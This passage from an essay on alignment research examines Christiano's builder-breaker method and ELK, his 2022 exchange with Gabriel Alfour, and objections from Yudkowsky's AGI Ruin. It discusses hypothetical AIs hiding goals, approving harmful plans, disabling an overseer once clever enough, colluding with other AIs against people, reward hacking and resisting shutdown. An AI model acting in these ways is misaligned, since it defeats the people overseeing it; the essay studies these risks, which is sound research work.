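Christiano has a partial answer to unknown dangers. One commenter on his method had distinguished between trying hard to think of failures and having an explicit argument, from plausible and fairly detailed premises, that a scheme won't fail. He regarded finding such an argument as a later stage of the same research. After a long and unsuccessful search for failure stories, a builder can ask why they seem impossible and try to show that none exist. This argument would depend on the breaker's imagination only in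 choosing which premises to doubt. But this stage comes at the end of the search, and no strategy for ELK has reached it.

### Plans that no model contains

Christiano had a related argument in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing, there was little time, and he thought people are bad at working on abstract problems with little feedback. He was especially worried that AI systems could suddenly change how they store and use information, which could make tools for inspecting them useless.

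They discussed a set-up in which one AI proposes plans and people judge them with the help of a supervising AI. In Alfour's hypothetical example, the supervisor can evaluate plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a harmful long-term plan, which the supervisor and the people approve.

Christiano questioned the step where the planner gains its new ability, asking how it learned to plan years ahead without practice and why the supervisor couldn't learn in the same way. In his version, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one network and learn from the same data. If the planner looks something up, the supervisor also receives the result.

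Christiano argued that training can always select a supervisor that reports what the planner implicitly believes, so it will select a different one only if that gets a lower loss. Alfour could have answered with ARC's own counterexample, the human simulator, whose loss is at least as low as that of the supervisor Christiano described. Christiano knew this, and told Alfour that his work focused on cases in which the planner understands something and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding to answer questions.

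Alfour made more progress when he argued that the danger could come from outside the network. AI systems use calculators, websites and their own notes, and a growing share of their thinking might take place there. He compared this to language, writing and markets, each of which he thought had moved humanity further from what evolution selected for. Developers might align a network in a narrow sense, but it could then become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned.

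At first Christiano thought this left the difficulty unexplained. If an AI is hard to align because it will build or join a bigger system that is hard to align, something must still make the bigger system hard to align. But he accepted that a model with a tool as simple as pencil and paper can think in ways the model can't on its own. In principle, such a system could deliberately take power from people without any representation of that fact inside the model. He also broadly agreed that training on human feedback, training on deliberately difficult cases and interpretability don't help with this risk.

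ELK doesn't help either. Suppose a model reads a page of notes, makes one small change, then starts afresh with the new page, and repeats this 10,000 times. Each change looks reasonable, but together they amount to a plan to steal the diamond. If someone asks about such a plan at any single step, even a perfect direct translator may say that the model knows of none, because at that step it doesn't. This isn't a counterexample under the rules of the ELK game, since the breaker has to show that the model knew of the plan. A builder could treat the model and its notes as one system and look for a reporter for both. But gradient descent has trained only the model, so ideas for finding an honest reporter during training would need rethinking.

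Christiano thought people could leave most of this problem for later. Before writing was invented, somebody might have worried about how it would change what people want. They could sensibly have tried to leave their descendants in a good position and let them deal with it. AI will make such changes faster, but he expected AI to become faster at understanding and managing them too. Alfour thought the changes could come too quickly. They agreed this was probably their main disagreement, but ran out of time to pursue it.

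This conversation is a good example of what the method can do, even though Christiano was mostly defending. Alfour began with a general worry that people can't predict sudden changes. Christiano kept asking him for a mechanism, and by the end they had described a failure that Christiano's favoured techniques didn't address. Soares faced much the same questions in his exchange but didn't describe such a failure. Asking for details can strengthen an objection as well as expose an empty one, but this seems to require a partner who keeps asking.

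They also disagreed about how much researchers can learn before it is too late. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating) in the laboratory in advance. If AIs that hide their goals turned out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study that in advance too. In one experiment he would find convincing, an AI has an overseer that corrects it whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well while the overseer can stop it, then disables the overseer as soon as it is clever enough, without any earlier failed attempt. He expected such a result, together with signs that real systems might be capable of a coup, to persuade the leading companies to slow down, though probably by no more than a year or two.

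Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade companies, since they could say that the system they had released was different. The later reward-seeking experiments with o3 support Christiano's claim that people can study something like this early, although they don't show an AI disabling anybody. Christiano's proposed experiment also fits Yudkowsky's condition for producing problems early, because someone had to imagine the failure before anyone could look for it.

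### What the game leaves out

Several remarks in *AGI Ruin* suggest further objections to builder-breaker search, although Yudkowsky aims them at the whole field.

Yudkowsky's complaint about researchers who propose solutions and leave others to find the flaws could apply to any method with separate builders and breakers. It doesn't fit ARC's daily work very well, because Christiano told Soares's readers that he spends a significant part of his time looking for the best arguments that his own plans will fail. It fits the 2022 contest better. Most entrants learned the game by proposing strategies, and people who learn it that way may practise only building, which Yudkowsky thinks is a less scarce skill than finding flaws.

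Yudkowsky also says that the field can't recognise real progress when it happens. If so, a player might spend years producing valid but unimportant counterexamples. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, admired Christiano's account of his method but noted that its central standards are all judgement calls, including when a failure story is plausible, when an algorithm is precise enough and when a proposal is sufficiently doomed. He also wasn't sure that using AI assistants was the right step after human feedback failed, since that might mean assuming that people already know how to build trustworthy ones.

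Wentworth's habit of looking for obstacles that recur across unrelated strategies is the best available remedy, because it replaces some of the judgement with counting. A beginner could notice that several strategies failed because of inaccessible information. But someone must still recognise when two failures with different details come from the same obstacle, and novices may disagree about that as much as they do about plausibility.

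Another limit, reconstructed here, is that a breaker examines only proposals somebody has made. Yudkowsky warns that AIs set to check one another might make a deal at people's expense (35). A breaker is unlikely to think of that until a builder suggests having AIs check one another. Debate does suggest this, yet the rounds described earlier focused on arguments too long to search rather than on collusion between debaters. ARC would reply that it tries to consider a whole plan and work on the step most likely to fail, and Demski likewise wants people to play the game with whole plans. That helps if the plans differ, but the contest's entrants converged on a few ideas, and if builders all propose similar plans, breakers will examine only those.

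ELK also sets aside much of what worries Yudkowsky's institute. Researchers there tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. The ELK report barely addresses this problem, because its predictor only forecasts and its reporter only answers questions. Christiano replies that the problems caused by gradient descent are the most likely to occur and seem to be part of any harder version of alignment. If developers can't get an honest answer about a diamond from a system that only makes predictions, they have little reason to believe an agent that says it won't resist shutdown.

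This justifies starting with ELK but doesn't make ELK sufficient. An agent that honestly says it will resist shutdown will still resist. Its developers could decide not to run it, but they would then need another system about as capable, which honesty alone doesn't provide.

Finally, finding problems doesn't solve them. Yudkowsky believes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, because the ideas that work would turn out to be simple. His example from machine learning is ReLU, a simple function that works much better in neural networks than the complicated sigmoid it replaced, but took decades to become popular. Builder-breaker search might help people look for such ideas, since it lets them discard bad ones in an afternoon. But a breaker can't tell a builder what the right idea is, and Yudkowsky says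 that surviving worlds would have a plan, which a long list of failures doesn't provide.

Christiano denied that surviving worlds need a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and saw no reason to defer to him about what successful plans look like. ARC has since published such a plan, and has been open about its director's low estimate of its chances and about Matolcsi's objections. Although the plan is unlikely to work, this is close to how Yudkowsky says people in surviving worlds behave.
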